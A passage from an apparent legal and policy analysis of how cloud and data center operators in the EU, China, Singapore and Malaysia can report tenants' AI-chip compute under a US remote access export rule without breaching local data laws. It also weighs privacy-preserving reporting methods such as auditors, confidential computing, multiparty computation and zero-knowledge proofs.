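The EU's Data Act has also given non-personal data some protection since it began to apply in September 2025. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take reasonable steps to keep foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if disclosure would conflict with EU or national law. Suppose BIS orders an operator in Frankfurt to produce a tenant's chip-hours, and German law protects them as a trade secret. If no international agreement supports the order, the operator can comply only if the American system requires a specific, reasoned and proportionate demand, allows a court to review objections, and lets that court consider the interests that European law protects.

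The operator must then disclose no more than the demand requires, and must tell the tenant beforehand unless secrecy is necessary to protect a law enforcement investigation. A supplier's commercial request for the same chip-hours is different because it isn't a government order. But if the supplier wants the data in order to give it to BIS, the Frankfurt operator would be unwise to ignore Article 32.

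The European Commission proposed changes to both the GDPR and the Data Act in November 2025, so operators should check the wording in force when they receive a request. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the American sanctions laws on its list, which mainly concern Cuba and Iran. The chip rules don't appear to be on that list.

### China's approval rules

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. It covers machine data and business records as well as personal data, and has no exception for small disclosures. Fines for serious violations can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the authorities can close the business. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires similar approval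 for sharing personal information.

Both articles depend on where the data are stored and who receives them, so they don't normally stop an operator in Johor from sharing its own Malaysian records. A parent company in Hangzhou that sends its shareholder register to BIS clearly falls under Article 36. The article's wording applies less clearly if the company sends the register to an American supplier, because a supplier is not a law enforcement body. But a Chinese regulator could treat the supplier as a go-between if everyone knows that BIS will get the register. China's ordinary rules on exporting data may apply even if BIS never sees the register.

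BIS's conditions for selling H200-class chips into China make this conflict hard to avoid. The applicant has to describe the Chinese recipient's customer checks and list certain remote users, and the recipient may well keep this information in China. A cautious recipient would ask the Chinese authorities for approval before sending the list. If they refuse, the applicant can't complete the application.

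### China's 2026 countermeasures

Two Chinese decrees issued in spring 2026 made it riskier to answer American questions. Both took effect immediately (Linklaters, 2026). Decree 834, on supply chain security, restricts how companies collect supply-chain information in China. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) explains that Article 13 of the decree covers questionnaires, supplier checks and audits but does not ban legitimate ones. Article 13 ties these inquiries to existing Chinese data and security laws, so an investigator who breaks those laws faces more risk than before.

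Decree 835 targets foreign measures that China considers improper claims of jurisdiction. According to *State Council Decree 835* (2026), a guide by the law firm CMS, the Ministry of Justice decides which measures qualify by considering whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a sufficient connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and companies. Once the ministry announces a finding, nobody may carry out the measure or help with it. A Chinese company or citizen can apply for an exception, but there is no public record of how the ministry handles applications.

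The ministry has already used the decree against requests for information. In May 2026, it made a finding against EU investigators' demands in a subsidy case involving Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In August, it made another over an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com. CMS interprets the JD.com finding as restricting the flow of information from China but not the investigation itself. The finding does not specify which requests are excessive, so suppliers and customers questioned by the investigators have to guess.

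After such a finding, China could put a foreign company that helps with a measure on its new Malicious Entity List. The authorities can then freeze the company's property in China, ban trade with it or stop data transfers to it. An affected Chinese company can also sue for its losses in a Chinese court. According to CMS, China had not publicly used the list by August, nor had it used the decree to order a named company not to comply with a foreign measure.

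The Commerce Ministry's older Blocking Measures may fit the remote access rule even better. They cover foreign laws that improperly restrict normal business between Chinese companies and companies in third countries. A rule that requires a Malaysian operator to get an American license to serve a Hangzhou retailer is an obvious candidate. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) reports that Chinese companies must report such restrictions to the ministry within 30 days. The ministry can then forbid compliance with the foreign law, and it has 30 days to decide on a company's request for an exemption.

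The ministry issued its first order of this kind on 2 May 2026, against American sanctions on five Chinese companies involved in Iranian oil transactions. By early December, it did not appear to have issued one against the remote access rule. It had threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China's foreign ministry also called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). That phrase is close to the language of Decree 835, but a spokesperson's criticism does not trigger the decree's legal consequences.

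On 30 November, the United States issued an advisory warning companies about these laws, citing six Chinese decrees since April that it said created greater risks for American companies' executives and employees. Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning* reports the Chinese Commerce Ministry's reply that the laws are defensive and that companies following Chinese law have nothing to fear. That assurance is of little help to a company that must also follow American law.

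### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act generally requires consent to disclose personal data, with exceptions that include some legitimate interests. It doesn't protect company records as such, and most of its rules don't apply to business contact information, such as a manager's name and office phone number. A company that sends personal data abroad must ensure comparable protection, for example through a contract. An order under the EAR isn't Singapore law, so it doesn't by itself excuse a disclosure.

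Singapore has no general law like China's Article 36 that forbids companies from answering foreign investigators. Confidentiality clauses and special secrecy rules, such as those for banks, can still prevent disclosure. Singapore's police and customs officers can demand records, so American investigators may do better to work with them than to write to an operator. Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the government was still assessing the remote access rule's effects when BIS announced it.

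Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act covers personal data in commercial transactions. It relies more on consent than the GDPR does and has no general legitimate-interest exception. Amendments in force since April 2025 let companies send personal data to countries with similar laws or adequate protection. Companies can justify other transfers with consent, a contract with the person, or suitable precautions.

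On 18 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers should comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The minister's support doesn't override a confidentiality agreement or supply consent under the privacy law, so operators should not treat it as permission to disclose data. Malaysia's planned data center law could, however, require operators to give specified records to a Malaysian authority.

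That would not automatically allow the authority to forward the records to BIS. Malaysia's privacy law does not bind the federal government, so the new law would need its own limits on use and sharing. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that Malaysia should first create a secure, confidential reporting system that identifies affected data centers without exposing commercially sensitive information. He also pointed out that colocation operators, which provide the building and power for other companies' servers, may know little about who uses the computing power. Operators that don't have the users' names could not report them, even if the law required it.

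### A Malaysian operator's reply to its supplier

Suppose an independent operator in Johor wants to buy more H100s, and its American supplier asks for every tenant's name, owners and monthly chip-hours. One tenant, a Malaysian company whose parent is in Hangzhou, rents 700 H100s. Another 30 are freelance developers in Germany and France who rent one H100 each. The operator advertises to people in the EU, so the GDPR applies to its handling of the freelancers' personal data.

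The supplier has a good reason to ask about Chinese ownership, but its request doesn't override the law or the tenant's contract. The operator could answer as follows:

| Item requested | What the operator can share | Basis | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the Chinese-owned company | The name, if the contract allows it or the tenant agrees | Contract or consent | The tenant may have a confidentiality clause |
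| Names of the European freelancers | Normally only their number and countries | The supplier doesn't need their names to count restricted companies' compute | GDPR and Malaysian privacy law |
| The tenant's parent company | Its name and location, preferably from public registers | Public information, contract or consent | Confidentiality; Chinese law if the records come from China |
| The parent's individual owners | Whether anyone in a listed country has control, without names unless needed | Limited disclosure, or consent for the names | Malaysian privacy law; Chinese law if the parent supplies the data |
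| The Chinese-owned company's chip-hours | A monthly total, if the contract allows it | Contract or consent | Trade-secret and confidentiality claims |
| The freelancers' chip-hours | One combined total | Individual figures aren't needed | GDPR and Malaysian privacy law |

The operator can collect all six items for its own accounts if it gives customers proper notice. To pass them to the Malaysian government, it needs a statutory demand, consent or another basis in Malaysian law. If BIS writes directly to the operator, Article 48 restricts how far the operator can rely on the letter as a reason to disclose the freelancers' data. Even if the operator sends the data only to its supplier, BIS can later require the supplier to produce it.

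Chip-hours are also a poor measure for the 12 million threshold, because a monthly total doesn't show a tenant's peak capacity. The operator could reveal less and give the supplier more useful information by reporting only the highest aggregate TPP that restricted companies could use that month.

Chinese law creates the hardest problem when the operator has to ask the Hangzhou parent for documents. The operator should first look in its own files and in public registers outside China. If those aren't enough, the parent may need advice on Article 36 and Decree 834, or approval from the Chinese authorities. The supplier can't accept a Chinese legal objection as an answer to its ownership question, and may have to hold the shipment until it gets the information some other way.

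If China later issued a finding or a blocking order against the remote access rule, the operator's position would depend on its ties to China. An operator with no staff, property or important suppliers there might accept the risk of a Chinese lawsuit. One with a Chinese investor could face a serious loss whichever country it obeyed. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) notes that Decree 835 claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China, a phrase broad enough that it might cover a foreign operator with a Chinese tenant.

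### Threshold-only reports and independent auditors

The simplest way to disclose less is to report only whether restricted companies' access is above or below 12 million TPP. The Johor operator could report this today on an ordinary form, although BIS does not appear to have approved a standard one. The report would keep tenants' names and exact usage private, but it would also hide that 58 more H100s would put the operator's Chinese-owned tenant over the limit.

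A threshold-only report wouldn't give the supplier all the ownership information it asks for, so the operator would also have to say whether persons in listed countries own or control any customers. The report also can't reveal a company that rents 700 H100s from each of four operators, because all four would truthfully answer "below".

BIS could look for such companies by asking each operator for a coded identifier of each tenant's parent company. A standard hash of the parent's Legal Entity Identifier would not hide it, because there are only a few million of these codes and anyone could hash them all on a laptop and look for a match. The operators would need a shared secret key or a more sophisticated matching method. The EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that coded personal data might not count as personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people.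 The sender, who has the key, must still treat the data as personal.

An independent auditor can check much more than a coded report would show. Cloud companies already hire auditors to examine their security, and customers get a report without seeing every record. Under the same arrangement, an auditor could check the chip inventory, trace the owners of a sample of tenants and recalculate aggregate TPP, then give the supplier only the conclusion.

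Showing records to an auditor is still a disclosure, so the operator needs a contract and a legal basis. Having a Malaysian auditor read the files in Johor can avoid sending the underlying records abroad. This is a proven way to protect commercial secrets, but the 12 million threshold has no established audit standard. The supplier also has to trust the auditor's sampling and independence.

### Confidential computing and cryptographic methods

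Confidential computing could replace some of the auditor's access to raw records. The operator would load its scheduler logs and ownership records into a protected part of a server's memory. A program that the operator and supplier had agreed on would calculate the peak and release only "above" or "below". Attestation would let the supplier check that an unmodified copy of the program had produced the answer.

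Processors and GPUs with this protection are already on sale, but an accounting service for export controls is still a proposal. The main technical worry is that the operator, who owns the server, can tamper with it physically. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) attached inexpensive equipment to the memory of servers with recent Intel and AMD processors and extracted secret attestation keys. A dishonest operator could use such a key to forge proof that it had run the agreed program. An auditor could reduce this risk by keeping the server somewhere the operator can't reach.

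Secure multiparty computation lets several operators calculate a combined total without showing one another their figures. Suppose four operators each have 11.1 million TPP to report for the same restricted company. One splits its figure into two numbers, such as 70.3 million and minus 59.2 million, and sends them to separate servers. The others choose different splits. Each server adds the numbers it receives, and the two sums together give about 44.4 million. Neither server learns any operator's figure unless the two share their data. (Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic in which each number on its own looks completely random.)

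Boston University researchers have used this technique with employers in the Boston area to calculate pay gaps without collecting each company's payroll data in readable form, so it is practical for simple sums across many companies. To count rented compute this way, operators would first have to agree on which tenants belong to the same parent company. Nobody appears to have built the full system for doing this.

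A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The operator would first publish a digital fingerprint of its monthly records, so that it could not later change them undetected. It would then produce a proof that, in those records, restricted companies' aggregate TPP never exceeded 12 million. The supplier could check the proof without seeing any tenant's name.

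The cryptocurrency exchange Binance uses a similar method to prove that it has correctly added up customers' balances. Each customer can check that the total includes their own balance and has a strong reason to complain if it doesn't. A restricted company, by contrast, would benefit if the operator left its chips out. A proof about compute would therefore need an outside check that the records were complete and that the operator had labeled each tenant correctly.

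Proving that the chips had run only a permitted recommender would take far more work than proving a sum. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes a system that could prove each step of training an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Each step took about 15 minutes to prove, and a real training run has many thousands of steps. The neural networks in Google's ads recommenders have five to 30 times as many weights, not counting their much larger embedding tables.
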